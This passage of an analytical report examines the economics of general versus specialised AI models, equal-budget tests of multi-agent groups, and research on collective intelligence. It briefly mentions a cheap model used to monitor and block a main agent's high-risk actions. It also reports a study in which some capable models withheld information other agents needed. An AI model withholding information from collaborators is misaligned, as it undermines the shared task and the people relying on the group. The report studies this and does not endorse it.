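Models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the basket compares what they charge, not the results they produce. On this measure, OpenAI's small model went from a fifth of the price of its larger model to a twentieth. A cascade that tries Luna first, then Sol if Luna fails, costs $0.20 for the first attempt and $4 for the second. If checking Luna's work is free, the cascade is cheaper than using Sol alone once Luna settles more than 5% of the work.

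The cost of checking now matters most. Using a program to test whether a balance sheet adds up costs practically nothing. If Sol does the checking, it must read the million input tokens, which costs $2 and raises the break-even to 55%. The break-even falls back to about 18% if Sol can reuse its cached reading when it has to redo the job, assuming that cached input costs a tenth of the full rate, as it did for GPT-5.6. A cheap model can also check an expensive one. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an automatic review mode in one of the company's products now uses Luna to block many high-risk actions by the main agent.

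At these prices, a purpose-built specialist is very hard to justify if Luna does the job adequately. Even a specialist that cost nothing to run would save the bank at most $0.20 per basket, so it would need 35,000 baskets, or 35 billion input tokens, a month to cover upkeep of $7,000. At June's price it would have needed about 3 billion tokens. If Luna can't do the job and the specialist can, the alternative is Sol at $4 per basket, and the specialist breaks even at 1,750 baskets a month.

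Posted prices can also rise. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 for input and $10 for output until 30 November, and twice that afterwards. A buyer who does the calculation during a promotion should redo it when the promotion ends.

### How fast the price of general models falls

A specialised model takes time to recover its development cost, so the buyer also needs to forecast the general model's price over that period. Estimates of how fast such prices change vary widely, mainly because studies measure different things.

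*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on the benchmark by the lowest available price per token, and the trend covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. An older Epoch AI estimate based only on price per token ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think their rates are lower partly because reasoning models can have a lower price per token but still cost more overall, since they use many more tokens.

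Prices also fell unevenly. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. If ordinary work follows the same pattern, falling prices threaten a model specialised in easy tasks less than one that competes near the frontier.

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, counting the tokens used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of their study, reports that OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than eighteen months later for 0.04 cents. The cost falls by an average of 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and 32%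 a quarter two years later. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman suggest that a new ability may sell at a scarcity premium until competitors catch up. Their method assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and developers may have trained their models to do well on these tests.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall across all the models on sale. At constant capability, the list price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), though it did not fall between January and July 2026. Models already on sale got only 7% cheaper, so buyers gained mostly by switching to new ones. In August, Zhu also reported a result for the price per completed task, but withdrew it in November because the token counts came from a single measurement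 that summer. The data are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price per task.

Whether a specialist is worth building can depend on which of these estimates is used. Suppose a workload costs $10,000 a month on a general model and would cost $2,000 on a specialist. At steady prices, the specialist saves $96,000 a year. If the general model's price falls 40% a year, the specialist saves about $76,000 in the first year, with further savings in later years. If the price halves every quarter, which is close to Epoch AI's rate, the specialist saves $24,000, $9,000 and $1,500 in the first three quarters, and after that the general model is cheaper. In that case, the specialist is worth building only if it costs less than $34,500 to build. However, the bank gets those falling prices only if it is willing to change general models every quarter.

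A fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, which seems to favour specialists. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rise in cost per task to longer tasks, and estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks that they complete half the time. If a person does a task for $100 and a large model does it for $3, even a free specialist would save only another $3, and a small difference in reliability would matter more than that saving.

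### Distillation and bundling

Large developers can supply the cheap models themselves. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. A bank can use this technique to make a specialist, but a developer can also use it to make a small general model. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which Belcak and colleagues cite in favour of small models, learned general reasoning from a much larger model's answers, and the smallest has 1.5 billion parameters. Because small models can be general, the economic case for them only partly supports the varied network that the patchwork hypothesis needs.

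Luna also shows how quickly a small general model catches up. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that Luna at its maximum setting scores the same as the full GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims that Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. It also suggests using Sol to plan a coding job and Luna to write and test the code. This divides the labour between two models, but one company supplies both and can test the whole arrangement.

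The same company can make its bundle hard to leave. Libnanews reports that Anthropic gives some subscribers $100 or $200 a month of credit for its API, the interface through which software calls its models, and that unused credit expires. Until the credit runs out, these subscribers can use Anthropic's models through the API at no extra charge, so an outside specialist is competing with a price of zero. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it also made Luna use up less of subscribers' allowances.

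Competition limits this advantage. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Woolf notes that without the price cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart. Firms can also fine-tune open-weight models on their own data to make specialised ones, but so far the price war has mainly made general models cheaper.

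### Transaction costs and the productivity J-curve

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are good at allocating work. He answered that using a market has its own costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms, and make sure the supplier delivers. When these transaction costs exceed the cost of organising the work internally, a firm does the work itself.

Giving a job to a general model that the bank already uses is like doing the work in-house. Buying the work from a specialised model's owner requires a security review, a contract, an integration, and a way to settle who pays for a wrong figure. Shared protocols make the specialised model easier to find and connect, but they help much less with agreeing on a contract or settling who pays for errors.

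Tomašev and colleagues argue that transaction costs determine how densely the network is connected. Suppose the bank has 100 jobs that it could hand to outside specialists. If a connection costs $50,000 a year, only five of the jobs would save the bank more than that, so it makes five connections. At $5,000 it makes 25, and at $200 it makes all 100. A drop in transaction costs can therefore cause the sudden spread of connections that worries Tomašev and colleagues.

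However, cheaper general models reduce these savings. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models get much cheaper, but a slight saving won't cover the cost of a contract. If a connection still costs $5,000 and the savings halve, some of the 25 jobs go back to the general model. The network becomes denser only if transaction costs fall faster than the savings, and legal fees, which are part of those costs, don't fall as fast as token prices.

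The productivity J-curve is a reason to expect slow adoption even where adoption pays. The early dip arises partly because statisticians count the money a firm spends on retraining staff and redesigning procedures as a cost, but mostly don't count the new procedures as output. Suppose the bank spends $100,000 on integration in the first year and saves $20,000. In the second year it spends $30,000 and saves $60,000, and in the third it spends nothing and saves $120,000. After one year the bank is $80,000 down, and someone who judged the project then would cancel it. It is $50,000 down after two years and $70,000 up after three.

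Falling prices are another reason to wait. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone should adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one is weeks or months away. Whether the bank should wait depends on how much of its integration work it could reuse with a different model. Standard interfaces let it reuse more, but they make switching to a better general model as easy as switching to a specialist.

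### When specialists win, and what that implies for general capability

The market favours a specialist when a buyer has a large volume of similar work, can check the results cheaply, and expects the task to stay the same long enough to recover the cost of training. It also favours specialists when the data can't leave the buyer's own machines, or when no cheap general model is good enough. Varied work in small quantities goes to a general model, as does work where an unnoticed mistake would be expensive. At late-2026 prices, a specialist is hard to justify if its only advantage is costing less than a frontier model, because Luna costs less too.

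Cheap specialists don't by themselves make a network generally capable. In a cascade, the large model handles whatever the small one can't, so the system costs less than the large model alone but covers no additional tasks. Adding a hundred specialists that match the general model at a twentieth of the price would not raise the network's score in its weakest domain. Only a specialist that outperforms the general model in that domain can do that.

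Lower costs might help indirectly in two ways. First, the bank could spend the savings on more attempts at the hard tasks, and an equal-budget comparison would show whether that improves the results. Second, if the bank had hired an outside Agent C to save a few cents a filing, it would already have a contract, an integration and a way of checking results, and it could reuse much of that when a specialist with a new skill came on the market.

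## Testing whether a group of agents outperforms a single agent

A bank that saves money by using cheap models can spend the savings on more agents. The larger group will often score higher than one agent, but it also makes more model calls, and extra calls help a single agent too. If the bank asks one model the same question five times and takes the most common answer, the result is usually better than a single run, even though the five runs exchange no messages. To separate the gain from communication and the gain from extra computation, researchers have to compare the group with a single agent given the same budget.

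Choi, Zhu and Li measured both in 2025 on 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averages their results. A single run scored 0.670. Five agents that debated for two rounds scored 0.715, which looks like a gain of 4.5 points, but a majority vote over five runs scored 0.747. In symbols,

group − one run = (vote − one run) + (group − vote),

which here comes to 0.045 = 0.076 − 0.031 (computed before rounding). Extra computation added 7.6 points and the debate took 3.1 away. The five votes were the debaters' own opening answers, so the agents would have done better, and more cheaply, if they had stopped before the debate began.

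### Running the comparison

PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, is a single-author preprint from November 2026 that sets out how to make such comparisons. Its procedure, slightly adapted, has six steps:

1. Choose tasks like the ones the group is meant to do, with answers that a program or a key can score. Decide whether every agent will see all the evidence.
2. Fix the budget, and name the resource that both sides will have in equal amounts, before seeing any results.
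3. Run one agent once on each task, with every tool that the group has.
4. Run that agent repeatedly, without communication, until it has used as much as the group will, and take a majority vote.
5. Run the group.
6. Subtract. The vote minus the single run is the gain from extra computation, and the group minus the vote is the gain from communication.

The budget is the hardest thing to match when comparing a group with a single agent. PACE lists six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to tools or checkers. No design can equalise all six. For instance, agents that work in parallel may finish sooner than one agent but use more tokens. A tester can match one or two resources and report the rest.

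If the tester matches total tokens, the group's budget is larger than the number of agents suggests, because agents read one another's messages. Suppose that K agents debate for T rounds, and that in every round after the first each agent reads the latest message from each of the others. One single-agent sample uses a prompt and an answer. The debate uses KT prompts and answers, plus (T − 1)K(K − 1) messages that agents reread. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, the debate costs as much as

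k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

single samples. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 10 = 20. A vote over five samples, one for each agent, would use only a quarter of the debate's tokens. Costs also rise quickly with group size: ten agents debating for two rounds cost as much as 65 samples.

Matching by money gives a different number of samples, because the reread messages are input, which providers sell for less than output. At the November price of GPT-6 Luna, output costs five times as much as input, so the five-agent debate costs as much as about 13 samples instead of 20. Caching could lower the number further. The tester has to choose between 13 and 20 before seeing the scores, because choosing afterward can sometimes let the tester decide which side wins.

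The group and the single agent can rarely be given exactly equal resources, but the test doesn't require it. A tester can claim that the group is better if it beats single-agent runs that used at least as much of the chosen resource, and can rule out a gain if single-agent runs that used no more did at least as well. The five-sample vote in Choi, Zhu and Li's study used less of the resource than the debate, so its result can count against the debate. If the vote had lost, that wouldn't have shown that the debate was better, because the debate used more.

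A majority vote also works only if separate runs can give the same answer, as twenty runs may for a revenue figure but won't for a financial report. For open-ended work, PACE recommends a baseline in which one more call reads all the samples and picks or writes the final answer. This involves a little communication, so the test then measures what longer exchanges add. If the group has a program that checks its work, the single agent needs the same program, or the test will mostly measure the value of the checker.

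Two more controls help testers avoid crediting a group with gains it didn't produce. First, testers can replace each message with one of similar length from a different task to see whether the content of the messages matters. In PACE's own experiment, debate scored 0.567 on a set of exam questions and debate with these irrelevant messages scored 0.550, so most of the debaters' success didn't depend on what they told each other. Second, testers can choose the group's design on one set of tasks and test it on another, which avoids most of the false gains that come from searching through many designs. In a simulation with 20 group designs, none of which was really better, testers who didn't account for the search certified a false gain 24.6% of the time.

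### How published gains fare against a vote

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this accounting to nine published studies with 516 group configurations. The group beat a single run in 123 paired comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer led when the single agent was sampled repeatedly. Most of those 53 original leads were small enough to be noise. Across all comparisons with a repeatedly sampled or budget-matched single agent, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to beat the single agent in 74% of cases. In the studies that enforced a shared budget, the average deficit was only 1.2 points.

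These averages don't measure how often groups help in general, because six of the nine studies began as sceptical audits and the shared-budget figure comes from only two studies. In one study that compared systems by plotting cost against accuracy, groups came out 2 points ahead, though budgets weren't matched on each task.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, through three rounds of debate on 250 exam questions. The debate used 19,571 tokens per question and scored 0.567, while a vote over 16 samples used 13,982 tokens and scored 0.581. The difference could be chance, but the results make it unlikely that debate has an advantage of more than about 4 points. The five debating agents also ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, against 2.4% for five independent runs. An operator who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore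 be misled far more often with debate than with independent runs.

A simple model in the preprint describes when debate lowers accuracy. In each round, suppose that a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability b. Over many rounds, the average agent's accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b).

With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the accuracy that agents move towards is about 0.67. Agents that start at 0.5 rise to 0.55 after one round, while agents that start at 0.8 fall to 0.76, so the same conversation helps weak agents but harms strong ones. The model unrealistically assumes that a and b stay the same however many of the other agents are right. In the model, a program that blocks most changes from right to wrong helps because it shrinks b, which brings the accuracy that agents move towards close to 1.

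### Which tasks reward a group

Exam questions give agents little to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, tested groups on longer tasks that require tools. They ran 260 configurations, combining up to nine models from three developers with six benchmarks and five architectures. The architectures were:

- a single agent
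- independent agents, whose outputs an aggregator joins together without comparing them
- a centralised group, in which an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results
- a decentralised group, in which all the agents debate with one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents.

Single agents and groups had the same prompts and tools, and the agents in a group could together take only as many steps as a single agent.

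| Benchmark | Single agent | Best reported group | Worst reported group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (junior analyst work) | 0.349 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 0.318 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 0.629 | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.344 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
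| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 0.522 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 35% to 63%. The average over all benchmarks and groups was −0.3%, which is a poor guide to how any one group did on any one benchmark.

The two extremes differ in how well the work divides. For a question about a company, one agent can read the news while another reads the filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent has to do these in turn and tends to cover each one thinly. In PlanCraft, making a wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks, and craft the wall. The group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which everyone could already see, to another. It used up its allowance discussing a job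 that needed only one agent.

Even on the finance tasks, most of the gain didn't depend on communication. Independent agents, which exchanged no messages, still gained 57%, about seven tenths of what the centralised groups gained. None of the five architectures used a majority vote, which might have closed more of the gap. Equal step budgets also didn't produce equal token use, since single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised groups at nearly the same success rate.

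### How far to trust the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents brings diminishing returns, and then losses, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. A buyer can apply it by running one agent first and considering a group only if that agent scores below the threshold.

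The threshold is still a rough guide. Decentralised groups gained a little on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 63%, and centralised groups lost heavily on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 34%. The statistical model behind the rule has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in held-out scores. A version using only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The statistical model is better at ranking designs. It picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for random choice. This result applies to benchmarks like those used to fit the model, and its score predictions are poor on new benchmarks. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold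 "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

As models improve, single agents exceed 45% on more tasks, and under the rule groups should gain less on those tasks. But for patchwork AGI, a network needs to be ahead only in domains where the best single agent still falls short, and the rule suggests that groups can still gain there.

Kim and colleagues reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures measure how much extra computation coordination failures caused, as estimated from records of the agents' work. The difference in wrong answers was much smaller. Independent groups failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification figures support central checking as a way to limit wasted work, but error amplification on its own did not significantly predict success once the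 researchers accounted for efficiency and other measures.

### When one agent has all the information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to match a group. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a group write from C. A message can leave out information about Y but can't add any that was not in C. In the notation of information theory,

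I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A single agent that sees C could, in principle, write the same messages to itself and reach whatever answer the group would have reached. It therefore can't do worse, provided that it makes perfect use of its context.

Real models don't meet that condition, because they overlook facts in the middle of long documents and are misled by irrelevant ones. The argument also assumes that a single agent can have all of C. If a news service owns one part of the evidence and a bank another, and neither will share its files, no agent has C and the inequality doesn't apply. The argument applies best when a single owner is deciding whether to divide up work that one agent could do.

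To test the argument, Tran and Kiela gave questions that require several linked facts to models from three families, and compared one agent with five group designs. Both sides had the same cap on thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. Averaged over models and question sets, the scores were:

| Thinking-token cap | Single agent | Best group design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.370 |
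| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.403 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.423 |

The 100-token row matters least because the models had almost no room to reason. With more tokens, the single agent leads, but its score hardly rises beyond 1,000 tokens while the groups catch up. A single agent is therefore the better choice on a small token budget, but on a large one there is little difference on these questions.

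Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context, using one model and a cap of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the words with random ones, the single agent still did better than a group that worked in sequence, but at 70% the group did clearly better. Masking words produced the same reversal. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not, so a long or incomplete context isn't enough to favour a group. All of these tests used text only, without tools.

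### Adding more agents

Sander, Pan and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested progressively larger groups of agents on Terminal-Bench (*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, July 2026). The three-agent group had a solver, a tester that could send work back, and a summariser. The larger groups added roles such as an explorer, a planner and an approver.

| Agents | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Output tokens for GPT-5-mini, relative to one agent |
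|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.296 | 0.097 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.341 | 0.090 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0.315 | 0.105 | 4.2 |

With the stronger model, accuracy peaked at five agents. The drop at seven may partly reflect the benchmark's time limit, since the average number of timeouts rose from about 3 with one agent to 50 with seven. With the weaker model, extra agents made almost no difference. Together with the 45% rule, this suggests that groups help when agents are good enough to use one another's work but still need it. The need for a minimum level of ability is consistent with Puelma Touzel's model of role-taking.

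The test did not use equal budgets, but its results allow a rough equal-budget comparison. Over three runs, the single GPT-5-mini agent solved 38 of the 89 tasks at least once, or 43%. If a reliable checker could pick out the successful run, three attempts by one agent would beat the five-agent group's 35% at only slightly higher cost. Many kinds of work have no such checker, so 43% is an upper limit. Without a checker, neither option is dependable, because for each of these systems, fewer than half of the tasks it solved at least once were solved in every run.

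### How groups go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways that groups of agents fail and sorted them into three categories. Kim and colleagues call these specification failures, misalignment between agents, and verification failures. The bank's four agents could have all three kinds of failure on a single report. Agent A might ask for "income" without saying whether it means net income. Agent C might notice that the company has restated its revenue and not tell Agent D. Agent A might then check that every section of the report is present without comparing any figure with the filings.

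A tester can learn more from recording these failures than from the final score, because each needs a different fix. Replacing the model may not fix any of them, but better instructions would fix the first, a shared record of findings the second, and a check against the source documents the third.

A group may reduce some failures that also occur in single agents. In Kim and colleagues' study, the rate at which agents lost track of earlier information fell from 16–25% to about 8% in centralised groups, because the orchestrator brought the pieces together. Coordination failures, which only a group can have, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrids. Tran and Kiela found 124 questions that one Gemini model answered correctly alone but not as a group. In 23 of these, the group had written down the right answer but left it out of its final reply.

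When each step depends on the one before, small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a five-step task succeeds about 77% of the time and a ten-step task about 60%. For a five-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99% of the time.

Errors compound in the same way when a single agent takes five steps, so compounding isn't an argument against groups as such. It hurts a group more than a single agent if handovers add steps or make them less reliable, and less if another agent catches mistakes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a checker finds and repairs 80% of the errors, the success rate rises to 99% for each step and 95% for the whole chain. A checker that is a copy of the worker and shares most of its blind spots might repair only 20% of the errors, in which case the chain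 succeeds 82% of the time. Sander and colleagues suspect something similar in their groups, where testers tended to accept the solver's reading of the task and the approver then had little reason to object.

### Groups of different models

Most of these tests use copies of one model, or models from one family, with different instructions. The patchwork hypothesis is about agents with complementary skills, so a poor result for five copies of Llama is only weak evidence against it. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, and they can't make up for skills they all lack by talking to each other.

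Mixing models doesn't automatically help, though. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed groups on the web-browsing benchmark. Centralised mixed groups scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored about 2 points higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a Qwen model. Their errors were less similar, but combining their votes improved the score by only 0.3 points. These models differ mainly in how good they are, and a weaker generalist adds little to a stronger one unless it is better at something.

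In *ToolOrchestra*, an NVIDIA-led team (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) built a group with more varied members. They trained an orchestrator, a model with 8 billion parameters, to direct web search, a code interpreter, models specialised in mathematics and programming, and large general models such as GPT-5. During training, the orchestrator earned a reward for a correct answer, adjusted for cost, delay and the user's preferences among tools. The team varied the available tools and their prices so that the orchestrator couldn't memorise which one to call.

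On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the system scored 37.1% against 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On a benchmark of tool use, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of steps and still outperformed an agent that used GPT-5 for every step. The single model cost more and scored lower, so the result meets PACE's condition for claiming a gain, at least over that model. Sampling a cheaper model many times and taking a vote might have been a stronger baseline, and the comparison leaves out the cost of training the orchestrator. Both scores date from 2025, so they don't show whether such a group would beat a current frontier model.

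The quality of the orchestrator made a large difference. When Su and colleagues only prompted existing models to orchestrate, GPT-5 passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while a small Qwen model kept calling GPT-5. Neither made good use of the specialists. A test with a bad orchestrator can therefore seriously underestimate what a group can do.

Several later systems follow the same idea. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding by groups of models, describes three of them. Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter model that designs which agents talk to which, Trinity learns which model should fill each of three fixed roles, and Fugu assembles a team of models for each request. *GVS5H* also presents its own method, which uses a manager and a shared record of the work, but makes no equal-token comparison for it. Instead, it examines whether the extra calls cost less than moving to a larger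 model. That is a reasonable question for a buyer, but it doesn't measure the gain from communication.

Sakana AI claims in *Sakana Fugu* that the strongest version of Fugu performed on a par with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview in a June 2026 evaluation. The company sells Fugu, and matching a model is not the same as beating it at equal cost. Parity would be an impressive result for the group if Fugu's pool contained only weaker models, but an orchestrator with either of those two in its pool could reach parity by sending that model every task. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs*, the company believes that orchestration matters most for long, messy tasks, which are also the hardest to score.

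Each of these groups has a single designer, which an open network lacks. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2026), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues note a lack of studies in which agents collaborate without a fixed communication protocol. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, eight models were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information that the others needed. Small incentives to share improved their results, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed for lack of skill. A group that fails a test may therefore have the necessary skills but not use them, and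 changing the rules could lead it to do so.

The groups tested are also much smaller than the networks the hypothesis describes. Sander and colleagues stop at seven agents, and Kim and colleagues at nine. Kim and colleagues' formula for the number of exchanges, fitted to these small groups, predicts about 157 for ten agents, against 7 for one. But in a network of thousands, each agent wouldn't talk to every other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that we don't yet know whether such a network would develop a useful division of labour or be overwhelmed by messages.

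### A test with complementary agents

Testing the hypothesis requires one more arm than the basic procedure, because a group of different models could gain an advantage from more computation, different errors or communication. Suppose the bank tests its network on 200 questions about companies. The single agent is the best model available, with every tool that Agents A to D have. All scores and prices are invented.

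| Arm | Cost per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, one run | $0.40 | 58% |
| Best model, ten runs and a vote | $4.00 | 66% |
| Four different models, runs worth $4 and a vote | $4.00 | 69% |
| Agents A to D, dividing the work and exchanging messages | $4.00 | 74% |

The network scores 16 points higher than a single run. Of these, 8 come from extra computation, 3 from using different models, and 5 from communication and the division of labour. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would make the gain from coordination look more than three times as large as it is.

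Even the 5-point difference is uncertain. Suppose the network is right and the mixed vote wrong on 30 of the 200 questions, and the reverse happens on 20. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about −2 to +12 points. With 800 questions and the same proportions, it runs from about 2 to 8 points, so the bank can be fairly confident that coordination helps. Running all four arms on 800 questions would cost about $9,900.

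That would show whether the group outperforms a single agent in one domain. Since generality depends on the weakest domain, the bank would have to repeat the test for contracts, lesson plans and negotiations, each time comparing the group with the best single model for that domain.

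## Using research on human groups to predict how agent groups perform

Testing a network separately in every domain would be slow and expensive. If groups that do well on a few tasks also do well on most others, a short set of tests might predict how a network performs on the rest. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in groups of people, and have also studied when groups fail to use what their members know. Evans and colleagues recommend such research as a blueprint for groups of agents, and note that almost nobody has applied it to AI reasoning. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to.

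### A general factor in human groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single score for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in two studies to find out whether groups have a comparable score.

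In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. The researchers correlated the groups' scores on each pair of tasks and then applied factor analysis. The first factor, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between groups as possible, accounted for 43% of that variation, and the next for 18%. At the end of the session, each group played checkers against a computer. The groups' checkers results had a correlation of 0.52 with their scores on the first factor, but a statistically insignificant 0.18 with the average intelligence of their members.

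The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variation. The final task was an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted the results of 63 people who did the task alone (r = 0.33). The group factor predicted how well groups did on it, but the members' average intelligence did not.

The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. If n tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first factor accounts for

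(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variation, so even five unrelated tasks would give 20%. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, for which the formula gives 42%. When Woolley and colleagues used a stricter method that counts only the variation the tasks share, the first factor accounted for 31% in the first study and 35% in the second.

Groups scored higher on the factor when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (r = 0.26) and when they shared speaking turns more evenly (r = −0.41 for unequal turn-taking). Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the score.

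### How much of the human factor survives

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that two artefacts had inflated this factor. Some groups seem to have made little effort, and a group that doesn't try will do badly on everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. The groups were also nested in clusters, and those in the same cluster may have similar scores for reasons unrelated to how well they work together.

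*g versus c*, a meta-analysis by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), reports a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on further tasks across 857 groups. This is half the correlation for checkers and leaves about 93% of the variation in performance unexplained. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every attempt by independent researchers failed at least partly.

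The largest pooled study, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How members collaborated predicted this factor best, followed by individual skill and group composition. Pooling provides the statistical power that most of the separate studies lacked. It doesn't settle the worry about independence, because Woolley and Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the original paper, also co-wrote this one. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and now favour a hierarchy with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

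The evidence still suggests that groups that do well on some tasks tend to do somewhat better on others, and that the way members work together matters. It is less clear that the factor is separate from members' individual ability. *High-performing teams*, a later study of small groups, cites work by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ.

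### A group factor in AI agents

Zhou, Liu and colleagues applied the procedure used on human groups to groups of agents in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups for Generalizable Multi-Agent System* (2026). They built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and varied which agents could read one another's answers. The groups did commonsense reasoning, mathematics, games, coding and writing. The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, about twice the figure for human groups, and the first factor accounted for 66.3% of the variation. A factor computed from four of the tasks correlated with the fifth at more than 0.8 in three cases and about 0.5 in the other two.

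This factor is stronger than any found in people, but it may simply reflect the abilities of the individual models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 single models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. A model that is good at one benchmark is usually good at the rest, so a group of good models will do well across tasks even if its members don't help one another. The data are also nested in the way that concerned Credé and Howardson, since the 108 groups were made from the same eight models and so are not independent cases.

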